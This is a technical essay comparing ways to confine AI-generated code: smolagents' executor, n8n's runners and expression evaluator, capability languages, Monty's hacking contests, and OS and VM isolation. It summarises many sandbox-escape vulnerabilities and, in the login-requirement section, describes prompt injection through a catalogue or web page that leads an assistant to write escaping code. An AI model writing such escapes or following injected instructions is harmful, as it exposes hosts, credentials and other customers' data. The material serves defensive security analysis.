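In version 1.13 of smolagents, an agent ran the model's code on the developer's own machine unless the developer chose otherwise. According to Hugging Face, the local Python executor that runs this code parses it into a syntax tree and carries out the operations one by one, rather than passing it to the ordinary interpreter. It refuses any kind of operation that its developers have not defined. By default, a script could import eleven modules, for purposes such as arithmetic and dates, and a loop stopped after a million iterations.

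Those are mostly static checks, which depend on how the code is written. Dynamic checks inspect values while the code runs. A developer at Hugging Face announced one that checks every value an operation returns. It allows numbers, text and lists, and uses a denylist to block functions and modules known to be dangerous. The developer warned in the announcement that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe".

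The executor shares a weakness with SCI, the Clojure interpreter that Borkent warned about. The executor interprets the script's syntax itself, but the script handles ordinary Python objects, which keep their usual links to other objects. Hugging Face acknowledged in its guide that an innocent-looking module can give access to a harmful one.

NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, published in July 2025, describes an escape from the executor in smolagents 1.14.0: a script could use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* shows that several people reported escapes from the executor to the bug-bounty site that July, but the site marked them as duplicates, so they don't count as further flaws.

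A different flaw followed in September. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), the executor did not fully check the specially named attributes that Python uses for introspection, so a script could escape. Version 1.21.0 included a fix, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reports that the fix was incomplete and that a development version of 1.25.0 was still vulnerable in March 2026. VulDB, which published the record, contacted Hugging Face beforehand and got no reply.

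VulDB scored that last flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the US government's analysts scored it 10.0. VulDB assumed that the attack would require some action by a user and that the damage would be limited, but the government's analysts assumed neither. Someone choosing an executor should probably plan for the higher score, since a restriction inside a process doesn't limit the damage once a script has escaped it.

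stack.watch, a site that lists vulnerabilities, includes another record from February 2026. In this one, a script could make the host send web requests on its behalf. That is authority without permission, in Miller and Shapiro's terms. The web library involved was not among the eleven default modules in version 1.13, so the flaw probably matters only where a developer has allowed it.

A researcher at the security company NCC Group advises developers not to add to the list of allowed imports. The researcher recommends limiting generated Python to logic, arithmetic and text handling, and routing any database or internet access through a narrow, purpose-built tool. This is good advice, but the spreadsheet assistant couldn't follow it exactly because the library that provides `groupby` isn't on the default list.

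An early Hugging Face guide described the executor as "designed for security". *Python code executors*, the company's reference for recent versions, states that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor, which runs the script in a container or on one of three commercial services.

Running the script in a remote sandbox creates a new risk when its results return to the host. Pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, can run code when loaded, so a script could escape the sandbox by returning a malicious pickle to a host that loads it. The remote executors now use a plain data format by default and keep pickle as an option for people who fully trust the environment.

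### Pyodide in n8n

An n8n workflow is a chain of steps called nodes. One node might receive an email, the next might pass it to an AI agent, and a third might add a row to a database. A Code node runs JavaScript or Python that the workflow's author supplies. n8n also stores the passwords and keys for the services it connects. The security company OPSWAT points out that an attacker who controls n8n can therefore move on to all of those services.

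Until version 2.0, n8n could run Python through Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. This let n8n, a Node program, run Python without a separate Python installation. Pyodide also looks like a strong sandbox, because WebAssembly code can use only its own region of memory and the functions that the surrounding program gives it. A bug in the interpreter's C code should therefore corrupt nothing outside that region.

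Pyodide receives many functions. Its developers designed it first for web pages, where Python code needs to change the page, so it includes a bridge that lets Python use JavaScript objects. In a browser, the browser's limits on the page still apply to anything Python does through the bridge, but in Node, JavaScript can ordinarily open files and start other programs.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), published on 26 December, describes a flaw that let anyone with permission to edit a workflow run any command on the machine hosting n8n, with n8n's own privileges. The flaw had existed since version 1.0.0 and has a severity score of 9.9.

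WebAssembly's confinement probably held, and scripts escaped through what n8n and Node made available around it. This is an inference, because OSV doesn't identify the layer that failed. It classifies the flaw as a protection mechanism failure, a category for missing or inadequate defences, and doesn't mention memory corruption.

n8n wasn't the only product with this problem. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that research presented at the DEF CON security conference in August exposed seven products through a Pyodide flaw.

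### The task runner and its two modes

Version 2.0 of n8n fixed the Pyodide flaw and, as n8n announced, turned on task runners by default. A task runner is a separate process that receives a script from the main program, runs it and returns the result. Before version 2.0, an installation with task runners switched off could run Code node scripts inside the main process.

The new Python runner uses ordinary Python, with a list of permitted modules and a validator that checks each script's syntax tree. This language-level restriction resembles RestrictedPython and is arguably weaker than Pyodide, because the interpreter doesn't run inside WebAssembly. Its advantage is that an operator can move the whole runner somewhere else.

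n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two ways to deploy it:

- **Internal mode.** n8n starts the runner as a child process on the same machine and under the same user account. The two processes have separate memory, but the kernel decides which files a process may open largely by looking at its user, so it gives the runner the same access as n8n.
- **External mode.** The runner operates in its own container beside the one that holds n8n, often called a sidecar. The stored credentials and the database stay in the main container.

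n8n calls internal mode "insecure by design" and advises against it in production. It is a useful correction to the advice that Python's developers gave Stinner, to put untrusted code in a separate process. A separate process helps only if it has fewer permissions than the host.

Researchers soon bypassed the Python runner's checks. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), published on 18 January, describes an escape that combined Python's text formatting with its error handling. Error handling had already caused security problems in pysandbox, vm2 and RestrictedPython. The attacker could take over the whole n8n installation in internal mode, but could run code only in the sidecar in external mode.

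On 4 February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) recorded another escape from the Python runner. The advisory, which also appears in Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape*, draws the same distinction between the modes and gives external mode a lower severity rating. Three weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) described an escape from the JavaScript runner. An attacker could use it to compromise the entire host in internal mode and might reach other tasks on the same runner in external mode.

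The Python escapes continued. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) records one in May and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) another in June, each of which let a script run any code in the runner's container. Corgea's *n8n* entry on CVE-2026-56777 describes a milder flaw. A script could get past the syntax-tree validator and reach the names that the runner's own code uses, and under one setting it could also read environment variables. (The advisory contradicts itself about that setting. It ties the leak of environment variables to having the protection switched off, then limits the whole flaw to installations with it switched on.)

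### Expressions in the main process

Task runners handle Code nodes, but n8n also evaluates expressions, which are short pieces of JavaScript that calculate a field's value. Almost any field in a workflow can contain one. n8n parses each expression and tries to remove or block dangerous constructs before evaluating it, much as AngularJS did with its templates.

CVE-2025-68613, the first of a series of escapes, let a user run code with the privileges of the n8n process, according to Rapid7. It affected versions as old as 0.211.0. n8n added several layers of defence to fix it, but OPSWAT reports that CVE-2026-25049 bypassed them because the checker mishandled one kind of syntax. OPSWAT criticises the patch for blocking a particular technique without fixing the weakness in the design. The same criticism could apply to many of vm2's repairs.

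In January 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed another escape, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) places on n8n's main node. In February, GCVE's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) reported "additional exploits" in the same evaluator. Corgea's *n8n* entry on CVE-2026-65591 reports a bypass of the check on property names that an expression computes at run time. ADsafe had needed a special run-time check for such names many years earlier.

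By that point n8n had a second expression engine, but the older one was still the default. n8n suggests switching engines as a temporary measure and warns that this doesn't fully remove the risk.

### How far each escape reached

The table sets out what an attacker gained from each flaw under the two modes.

| Flaw | Layer that failed | Reached in internal mode | Reached in external mode |
|---|---|---|---|
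| CVE-2025-68668 | Sandbox around Pyodide | Host machine, with n8n's privileges (before the new runner) | Does not apply |
| CVE-2026-0863 | Python runner's checks | Whole n8n installation | Sidecar only |
| CVE-2026-25115 | Python runner's checks | Same access as n8n | Sidecar only |
| CVE-2026-27495 | JavaScript runner's sandbox | Whole n8n host | Other tasks on the runner |
| CVE-2026-42234 and CVE-2026-49444 | Python runner's checks | Same access as n8n | Runner's container |
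| CVE-2026-56777 | Syntax-tree validator | Runner's internal names, sometimes environment variables | The same |
| Five expression flaws, from CVE-2025-68613 to CVE-2026-65591 | Expression checker | Whatever the n8n process can reach | The same, because expressions run in the main process |

The internal mode entries for CVE-2026-25115, CVE-2026-42234 and CVE-2026-49444 come from n8n's general description of that mode, because the advisories don't give this information. The last row is also partly inferred from two facts: n8n's version 2.0 notes indicate that the move to task runners left expressions in ordinary fields unchanged, and the January escape ran code on the main node.

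CVE-2026-0863 gives the clearest comparison of the two modes because the script and the mistake in the checks are the same in both, so the difference in damage comes from the permissions around the runner. No published experiment has measured this, but it follows from how the modes work, and separate advisories for the Python and JavaScript runners support it.

Even in external mode, customers' data passes through the runner, so a script that escapes may be able to read or alter the next task's data. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends further restrictions on the sidecar, including an unprivileged user account, a read-only file system and a rule that stops scripts from reading environment variables through system files.

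Operators also have to make sure they are using external mode, because n8n lists internal mode as the default. GCVE gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but n8n's setup guide tells operators to add the second container themselves. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* schedules a version for October 2026 that requires self-hosted installations to use Docker, and the setup guide deprecates internal mode from that version on.

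### The login requirement

All the n8n flaws in the table required a logged-in user, usually one with permission to create or edit workflows. This arguably makes them much less serious than their severity scores indicate, because a stranger on the internet could not exploit them directly and a company can choose who builds workflows.

The requirement reduces the risk, but the sandbox is still necessary. An employee who may build workflows for the sales department isn't automatically entitled to the payroll database's password, and attackers also steal accounts. In early November 2026, almost ten months after n8n published a fix, the chance of someone exploiting CVE-2026-0863 within 30 days was about 9%, according to EPSS, a statistical forecast that GCVE includes in its records. That was higher than for 95% of vulnerabilities.

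The argument is weaker still when a model writes the code. Suppose an employee asks a coding assistant to write a Code node that extracts prices from a supplier's catalogue, and gives it the catalogue as a reference. Instructions hidden in the catalogue could change the code the assistant writes. The employee logs in, pastes the code and saves the workflow. n8n checks that the employee's account is valid and runs the code, even though the supplier, who has no account, influenced it.

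The smolagents records describe this kind of attack more directly. GCVE's entry for CVE-2025-9959 lists no required privileges, because the attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious script. One of the duplicate reports on huntr's list concerned code that a model had generated after searching the internet. The attacker still has to get the model to write a working escape, and the model may refuse or make a mistake. But an agent that reads many web pages gives the attacker many chances, and a working exploit was already public for some of these flaws.

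n8n's usual temporary advice for installations that can't upgrade is to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. For model-written code, the company would also have to trust every document and web page that the model had read.

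## Languages and interpreters designed to confine code

Smolagents and n8n start with a language that gives programs broad access to the machine and then try to remove that access, as pysandbox and vm2 did. A defender of language-level restrictions can reply that these projects' failures show only how hard it is to remove powers from a permissive language. If a language gives a program only what the host provides, there is much less to remove. New features are also less dangerous, because a new kind of loop or error can't expose a file that the host never gave the program. This is the best argument for confining model-written code inside an interpreter, and programmers have been testing it since the 1990s.

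### A program with one log

Confinement of this kind relies on object capabilities, which are references that provide the only way to use an object. A program without a reference to a file can't name the file. The language must ensure that programs can't invent references by, for example, treating a number as a memory address. It must also keep an object's private variables private, and the names available to every program must give access only to harmless things such as arithmetic. A program can then get a reference to an object only by creating the object, having the reference from the start, or receiving it from something that already had it.

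Suppose the spreadsheet company lets outsiders write plug-ins, and a plug-in should be able to add lines to a log and do nothing else. In a version of JavaScript that follows these rules, the host could write:

```javascript
function makeLog(file) {
  return harden({
    append(text) { file.addLine(text); }
  });
}
plugin(makeLog(file));
```

The host starts with `file`, an object that can read, change and delete the log. `makeLog` creates a new object with a single function, `append`, which uses `file` but never returns it. `harden` makes the new object unchangeable. The last line runs the plug-in with that object as its only argument.

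The plug-in now holds one object, which gives access only to `append`, and `append` returns nothing. The plug-in can therefore reach nothing else except harmless built-in objects. It can't read earlier entries, delete the log or use the network, and a reviewer can confirm this from a few lines of code without studying the rest of the host.

Tav's safelite used the same pattern, but Python doesn't keep a function's variables private.

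The plug-in can still misuse the power it has. It can fill the disk or write false entries, which may do harm if another program acts on the log. The host's developers know exactly what they have granted, but they still have to decide whether it was safe to grant.

### E and Joe-E

Mark Miller and colleagues created the language E in 1997 around these rules. E ran on top of Java, whose libraries break the rules by letting any program open a file by name. E's developers therefore had to go through Java's libraries and hide the methods that gave code this kind of access, which they called taming.

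The company Combex used E to build an experimental web browser for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The component that displayed web pages received only the access it needed, because the designers assumed an attacker might have written it. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the browser in 2002 and found mistakes that an attacker could have exploited, including some in the taming, but they considered the architecture promising. Taming is a weak point because whoever approves a library method has to understand everything it can do.

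Joe-E, which Adrian Mettler, Wagner and Tyler Close described in 2010, is a subset of Java. A checker rejects programs that use features incompatible with capabilities, such as mutable global variables, and it permits only library methods that Joe-E's developers approved. Programs that pass are still ordinary Java, so programmers can keep their usual tools.

These rules make some guarantees easy to check. If a Joe-E function receives only unchangeable data, it can affect the rest of the program only through the result it returns. That is very close to what the spreadsheet assistant needs. The guarantee depends on the checker, the approved library methods, the Java compiler and the Java runtime. It does not limit how long the function runs or how much memory it uses.

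### Caja and Hardened JavaScript

Miller later worked at Google on Caja, which brought object capabilities to web pages that host strangers' JavaScript. Caja rewrote each script to add checks and gave it only the objects that the page supplied. In 2010, Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja is capability-safe, which means roughly that its programs can't get around the rules for obtaining references. Their proof covers a mathematical description of the language, not the code that Google shipped.

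Google archived Caja in January 2021, saying that nobody had been actively maintaining it to keep up with web security research, and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Even with a sound design, Caja needed continual updates because JavaScript and browsers kept changing.

Hardened JavaScript, Caja's successor, uses features added to JavaScript since Caja. Before running any untrusted code, the host freezes the built-in objects and blocks the ways those objects could be used to create code with the host's powers. The host then runs each script in a compartment with its own global names, to which it adds whatever the script needs. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses Hardened JavaScript to confine plug-ins.

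Hardened JavaScript removes the main weakness of vm2, which is that a script can follow a link from any unwrapped host object to the host's powerful built-ins. In Hardened JavaScript, the host and the script share the same frozen built-ins, so the script gains nothing by following that link. The host can still mistakenly give the script an object that is powerful in itself. The host also has to give up libraries that modify the built-ins and trust any code that runs before the built-ins are frozen.

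Researchers found a flaw in Hardened JavaScript, published in August 2023 as CVE-2023-39532, that could let a script leak information or run arbitrary code, depending on the host. One form of import in JavaScript is part of the language's syntax and not an object, so freezing objects doesn't disable it. Hardened JavaScript has to look for it in the source text, and the check missed one case. This check was the one part of the design that worked like a conventional source filter. The host also has to trust the underlying JavaScript engine.

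### Starlark

Starlark avoids much of this difficulty by leaving out features that Python has. Google designed it for Bazel, a tool that builds large programs from their source code, and made it look like Python so that engineers could learn it quickly. A Starlark program has no built-in way to open a file, use the network or read the clock. Starlark also lacks Python's classes and exceptions, so it has none of the error objects that caused trouble in pysandbox and RestrictedPython.

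The language can still do useful work. Starlark can't load the library behind `groupby`, but a model could write the spreadsheet assistant's calculation like this:

```python
def totals_by_region(rows):
    totals = {}
    for row in rows:
        region = row["region"]
        totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + row["q3_sales"]
    return totals
```

Standard Starlark has no `while` loops or recursion, so a program can loop only over finite collections. Every program therefore finishes eventually, which nobody could check for arbitrary Python programs. But the host still needs a time limit. Four nested loops, each over 10,000 items, make 10^16 passes, which would take more than three years at 100 million passes a second.

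The host has to trust the Starlark interpreter, which exists in Java, Go and Rust versions, and every function the host adds to it. For example, Bazel's Starlark scripts can't run a compiler, but they can describe a command that Bazel then runs. Starlark's restrictions don't apply to that command, and Bazel has a separate sandbox for it.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly confines the compiled program, so programmers can still write in languages such as C and Rust. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory, and its instructions can read and write memory only within that block. If the block is one megabyte long, an attempt to read the two-millionth byte stops the program. The module also can't make system calls. It lists the functions it imports, and the host decides what to supply for each. A module that imports only a function for printing answers can calculate and print them.

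A WebAssembly runtime checks that a module's instructions use values of the right types before running it, so the host doesn't need to trust the compiler that produced it. In 2018, Conrad Watt used a proof assistant to check the type system and found errors in the draft specification, which WebAssembly's designers then corrected.

The runtime has to translate a WebAssembly module's instructions correctly for the processor, and sometimes it doesn't. CVE-2023-26489, disclosed in March 2023, describes a mistake in how the Wasmtime runtime calculated memory addresses on common processors, which could let a malicious module read and write outside its own memory. In 2022, Jay Bosamiya, Wen Shih Lim and Bryan Parno had built a WebAssembly compiler and proved that its output stays confined, which showed that a proof can cover this step too. Such a proof greatly reduces what the host has to trust,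 but it doesn't cover the functions the host supplies. Those functions can give code too much access, as they did in the seven products exposed through Pyodide.

### Why Java and .NET gave up

Java is evidence that planning for confinement from the start is not enough. Its first release, in 1996, had memory safety, a bytecode verifier and a Security Manager for confining applets from websites. Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025.

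JEP 411 and JEP 486, the proposals to deprecate and then disable Java's Security Manager, give several reasons for doing so. Browsers had stopped supporting applets, and hardly anyone used the Security Manager on servers. It also took a lot of work to maintain, because more than a thousand library methods had to check for permission and any new feature might need further checks. Developers found it hard to work out which permissions a program needed, so many gave up or granted all of them. The proposals suggest containers and other protections outside the process as alternatives.

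Microsoft's .NET had a similar mechanism, Code Access Security, which gave code different permissions according to evidence such as its origin. Microsoft left it out of .NET Core, the redesigned version of the platform. Microsoft explains in its documentation that code could raise its own privileges in too many cases, and that the mechanism complicated the platform and could slow down programs that didn't use it. It tells developers to rely instead on boundaries that the operating system provides, such as separate user accounts, containers and virtual machines.

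Java had many sandbox escapes, although the Java proposals emphasise maintenance burden and lack of use more. In 2016, Philipp Holzinger and colleagues studied 87 public Java exploits and traced them to nine recurring weaknesses. One was the confused deputy, in which an attacker gets trusted code to misuse its permissions.

Advocates of object capabilities can reasonably answer that Java and .NET let any code name a powerful method, then relied on that method to identify its caller and check the caller's permissions. A single method that omitted the check, or checked the wrong caller, could let code escape the sandbox. In the log example, there is no such method to call and no caller to identify. Still, Sun, Oracle and Microsoft could afford far more engineers than most sandbox projects, and they had controlled their languages from the beginning. A small language has a better chance partly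 because it has no large library to defend.

### Monty's design

Monty, the Python-subset interpreter that Willison compiled to WebAssembly, applies these ideas to model-written code. Its developer, Pydantic, sells services based on it and so has an interest in how secure it appears. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a script can't read a file or open a network connection, because the interpreter contains no operation that does either. When the script needs something from outside, the interpreter pauses and passes a request to the host, which decides how to answer. If the host shares one of its objects, the script can use only the attributes and methods on an allowlist, which is empty by default.

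Pydantic also describes the risks that developers must handle themselves. Any function the host adds runs with the host's full authority, so one that can fetch any address gives the script access to the whole internet. The host must also load saved copies of a paused script only from a trusted source, because Monty doesn't check them for tampering.

Monty's language has grown quickly. Pydantic acknowledged that early versions lacked classes, match statements and context managers. Willison thought this mattered little for models, since an agent can read the error message when a class doesn't work and try something else. By the autumn of 2026, Monty supported match statements and a common kind of class. Scripts still can't install third-party packages, though, and Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* recommends a container or virtual machine for coding agents that need a full computer. The new language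 features are less dangerous than new features in RestrictedPython, because a class in Monty can be used to reach only other things inside Monty, but they do add interpreter code that could contain bugs.

Pydantic has some evidence that the restricted language is useful. In its internal benchmark of eight models from October 2026, seven had higher success rates on long tasks when they could write code for Monty than when they used ordinary tool calls, by between 3 and 44 percentage points. The eighth succeeded every time either way. Pydantic hasn't released the test program, and it didn't compare Monty with full Python, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the missing features reduce the success rate.

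### The three contests

In *Hack Monty*, Colvin (2026) announced the first contest on 20 April. Anyone could send Python code to a server whose only sandbox was Monty. The server held one secret in a file and another in an environment variable, and reading either would earn $5,000. Colvin wanted to find weaknesses before Pydantic stopped calling Monty experimental.

The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, and people sent in 65 claims. Some of those who thought they had won had read a fake secret that somebody had planted where the real one was supposed to be. This was possible because a mistake in the contest's imaginary file system let one visitor write a file that others could read. Colvin attributed the mistake to a badly designed interface in Monty, which he had then misused. The flaw didn't expose the host, but in a real product it could have passed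 one customer's data to another.

The real escape came less than 48 hours after the launch, when Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs ran code on the server and read the environment variable (Hewitt, 2026, *Hack Monty*). The cause was a use-after-free bug, the same class of flaw that Wiz had found in Redis.

Rust is supposed to prevent such bugs. Its compiler normally lets a program change a piece of data only when nothing else is using it, which is awkward for an interpreter whose objects refer to one another. Rust has safe ways around this, but Monty's developers thought these would make the interpreter slower and more complicated, so they wrote their own in "unsafe" Rust, marked sections of code where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. That code depended on Monty's garbage collector never discarding an object still in use, but the collector sometimes did.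 According to Hewitt, without the unsafe code, the collector's mistake would probably have caused a crash or a wrong answer, and almost certainly not an escape.

Pydantic corrected the collector and reviewed the unsafe sections again. Hewitt wrote that the developers were more confident than ever in Monty, and that finding a single vulnerability after more than a million attacks was a credit to its design. The number of requests is weak support for that claim. It averages about 2,300 per address, and many requests may have been variations on the same failed idea. Colvin (2026) was more careful in *Hack Monty 2*, pointing out that 1.5 million requests don't cover every possible attack. The way Monty broke is better evidence for the design. Nobody reported reaching the host by following Python's objects, as attackers had done with pysandbox within hours. The failures were in the underlying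 memory management and the host's code around Monty.

AI tools may have helped to find the first escape. Veria Labs builds AI agents that search for vulnerabilities. Stanislav Fort, who discovered the file-system flaw, co-founded AISLE, and another of its founders told Open Source Security (2026) that the company set out to use AI to fix vulnerabilities on a large scale. But Hewitt doesn't say how Veria Labs or Fort worked, and researchers at AI companies can still find bugs by hand.

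The second contest began on 30 May with a prize of $10,000. Prefect, which uses Monty inside its own software, said it helped sponsor the contest because an escape from an interpreter running inside the host compromises the host. This time nobody escaped. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports some crashes and ways to exceed resource limits, but no bounty was awarded. That result is encouraging because the prize had doubled and newcomers could study a detailed account of the earlier bug, but contestants had only about two months, and Pydantic didn't report how many people took part.

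The third contest ran in August and offered up to $20,000. Under the rules in Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, each connection had its own process but no second sandbox. Pydantic also offered to pay for crashing the server that managed those processes, or for reaching files outside a folder that the script could use. Pydantic's later product page mentions the contest but gives no result. By 24 November, Pydantic (2026) had released version 1.7.0 and labelled it stable. That suggests the contest revealed nothing Pydantic couldn't fix, but it doesn't show that nobody escaped.

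### Moving Monty into a separate process

By the third contest, Pydantic had stopped running Monty inside the host's process, its biggest change to the interpreter. The Python and JavaScript packages for servers now start a pool of worker processes and run each script in one of them. Pydantic's reason is that nobody can make the interpreter completely crash-proof against hostile input. If a worker crashes, the host replaces it and carries on. If a script ignores its time limit, the host can kill the worker, which pysandbox and vm2 couldn't do from inside a single process.

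The change also limits what an attacker gains from another memory bug. Workers start without the host's environment variables, so the secret that Kwan read would not have been there. The host treats everything a worker sends back as untrusted. But by default a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before the host replaces it, so an attacker who compromises one could see later customers' data. Pydantic advises setting the limit to one session when customers don't trust each other.

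Speed was the main reason for avoiding containers. Pydantic's *Monty* reports that obtaining a new sandbox takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a local Docker container. The developers took these measurements themselves, and the comparison somewhat favours Monty because its workers were already running, while each container started from nothing. Even so, an application can apparently use a separate process without the delay that once made in-process sandboxes attractive.

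A local worker still has no container or system-call filter around it. An attacker who took control of one could probably open any file the host's user account can, much as in n8n's internal mode. Running workers on another machine avoids exposing the host's files, and Pydantic's commercial version adds operating-system isolation.

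## Isolation by the operating system and by virtual machines

Moving Monty into a separate process didn't by itself protect the host's files, because the process kept the host's permissions. A boundary outside the process protects the host by removing most of those permissions. The script can then use all of Python, including following frames and looking up hidden attributes, because the process holds nothing worth stealing and an escape from the language gives the script only the permissions the process already has.

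Isolation by the operating system weakens most of the arguments against sandboxing Python. The many routes between Python's objects no longer matter, including any that new versions add, because a new kind of error object doesn't add a system call to Linux. An attacker who takes over the interpreter's memory still has to go through the kernel to reach anything outside the process. However, the host and the script can no longer share objects directly, as Stinner found with the last version of pysandbox.

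### Separate processes and user accounts

The kernel gives each process its own map from the addresses its code uses to places in physical memory, and the processor applies the map to every read and write. A script in another process can't read the web server's password because none of the addresses it can use map to the memory where the password is stored. This holds for C code and for a corrupted interpreter as well as for Python.

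Files need separate protection. Linux records an owner and a set of permissions for each file and checks them against the user account of any process that tries to open it. A script that runs under the host's own account, as in n8n's internal mode, passes that check for all the host's files. A script that runs under a new account that owns nothing can open only the files that every account can read, which usually include system libraries and quite a few settings files. It can still use the network, which ordinary file permissions don't cover. The kernel can also limit the process's time and memory.

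The two processes still share the same kernel. Linux had about 350 system calls in 2019, according to gVisor (2019), a container sandboxing project. A bug in any of these calls could give an attacker control of the machine. Starting a process takes a few milliseconds at most, though starting Python and loading a large library takes longer.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

A script that adds up sales figures needs only a fraction of those 350 calls. With seccomp, a feature of Linux, a process can give the kernel a filter that lists the calls it may make. The kernel then checks every call against the filter, and refuses the call or kills the process if the filter doesn't allow it. The process can't remove the filter, and any process it starts inherits it, so the host installs the filter before running the script. The earliest version of seccomp, from 2005, allowed only four calls,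 mainly for reading and writing files that were already open and for exiting, which is too few for Python because it also needs calls to obtain memory.

The filter is an allowlist, like the table of names that a Lua host supplies, but the kernel enforces it. The filter can check only which system call the process is making and the numbers passed with it. For a call that opens a file, those numbers include the memory address of the file's name but not the name itself, so the filter can forbid opening files but can't permit one file and forbid another. The host can get around this by opening the spreadsheet itself and passing the open file to the script. Landlock and AppArmor, two other Linux mechanisms, can restrict files by location.

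The filter adds almost no start-up time, but the kernel has to evaluate it on every legitimate call as well (gVisor, 2024). The harder part is writing a good filter. gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains that a filter has to be tailored to what one program needs, which can be impossible if the program relies on a very broad call such as `ioctl`, used for all sorts of device requests. A filter loose enough for any program leaves most of the kernel exposed. This is a problem for model-written code because the operator doesn't know which libraries the next script will use. The script also makes every allowed call directly to the host's kernel, so it is "only one system call away from host compromise" if that call has a bug.

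### Containers

A container combines seccomp with two other Linux kernel features, namespaces and control groups. PrivSec.dev's *Docker and OCI hardening* describes containers as "glorified namespaces at their core". A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the list of running processes, the network connections or the file tree. When a script in a container opens `/data/sales.csv`, the kernel looks for that file in the container's tree, which doesn't include the host's files. A container whose network namespace has no connections can't reach the network. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the container's processes can use.

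Containers resemble Lua's environments in that the host decides what each name refers to. A container's weakness is that the script makes its system calls to the same kernel that isolates it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional choice as one between virtual machines, which are secure but have high overhead, and containers, which have low overhead but are less secure. According to acolyer's (2020) summary of the paper, realistic containers may need hundreds of system calls. They also need `/proc` and `/sys`, two sets of special files used to read information about the kernel and change its settings. An operator can block more system calls, but some programs will then stop working.

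The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised against relying on containers alone. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its 2022 and 2024 guidance, the separation that the kernel provides for a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary by itself. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as the bare minimum. It advises using containers inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the program doesn't need.

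Companies that run containers on a large scale take much the same view. Google Cloud calls a container a security boundary, "albeit not a very strong one", because it is larger and more complex than a hypervisor. Google aims to put at least two different boundaries between code it trusts and code it doesn't. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, notes that kernels usually have a larger attack surface than hypervisors and that operators can combine the two.

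### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program with few permissions. Suppose a script asks for its own process number. gVisor intercepts the system call, and the Sentry looks up the number in a table of its own and returns it. The host's kernel never receives the request. If the script asks to read a file, the Sentry usually has to get the contents from a companion process called the Gofer, which can use files but not the network. In the 2019 design, the Sentry couldn't open a file itself.

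PyPy's sandbox worked similarly, but it depended on build tools replacing every external call in the interpreter. gVisor intercepts system calls, so it also covers C libraries and an interpreter that an attacker has taken over.

In gVisor's 2019 figures, the Sentry provided 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls to the programs inside. The Sentry itself needed 53 of the host's calls, or 68 with networking, and seccomp blocked the rest. These counts understate the benefit, because a script in a container chooses the details of each call that reaches the host, whereas the Sentry makes its own calls and never passes a script's call through. An attacker would have to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The Sentry is written in Go, a memory-safe language, which rules out most bugs of the kind that exposed Redis.

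gVisor can't run programs that depend on parts of Linux that the Sentry lacks. Programs that make many system calls may also run more slowly. Its developers say that it keeps the fast starts of containers, and it gives memory back to the host when a program no longer needs it, which an ordinary virtual machine doesn't readily do.

### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel. The processor runs most of the guest's instructions directly but switches to the hypervisor when the guest does something that needs the host, such as writing to a disk. On Linux, part of the hypervisor, called KVM, is in the host's kernel, and the rest is an ordinary program that simulates the disk, the network card and other devices. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine, and needs another bug in the hypervisor or the simulated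 devices to reach the host.

The program containing that bug can be large. QEMU, which is often used as the ordinary program, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system secure, because simulating a device can be more complicated than handling a simple system call. gVisor competes with virtual machines, but the point is fair and explains why Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote a replacement for QEMU.

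AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers, originally used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another and virtual machines to separate customers. Giving every program its own QEMU virtual machine would have taken too much memory. A Lambda program may use as little as 128 MB, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them. QEMU adds about 131 MB per virtual machine, so 8,000 virtual machines would need more than a terabyte before any customer's program had loaded.

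Firecracker, the replacement, adds about 3 MB per microVM, or 24 GB for all 8,000. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust code and leaves out displays, speakers, USB and most other hardware. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* lists little more than a network device, disk storage and a keyboard with one button. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a program called the jailer confines it before the guest starts. Farrow (2020), in *Musings*, reports that seccomp limits the process to 24 system calls and 30 kinds of `ioctl` request. An attacker who breaks out of the guest through a simulated device is therefore still confined to a process that can do very little.

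An ordinary virtual machine takes seconds to start. AWS says Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds, and acolyer puts it at about 100, or 150 including the request to start it. In 2020, Firecracker managed only about 13,000 disk operations a second on hardware capable of 340,000, but that hardly affects a script that reads one spreadsheet. Firecracker still uses KVM, so the trusted computing base includes much of the host's kernel as well as Firecracker's own 50,000 lines.

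### The boundaries compared

| Boundary | Mechanism | Still shared with the host | Size of the interface | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
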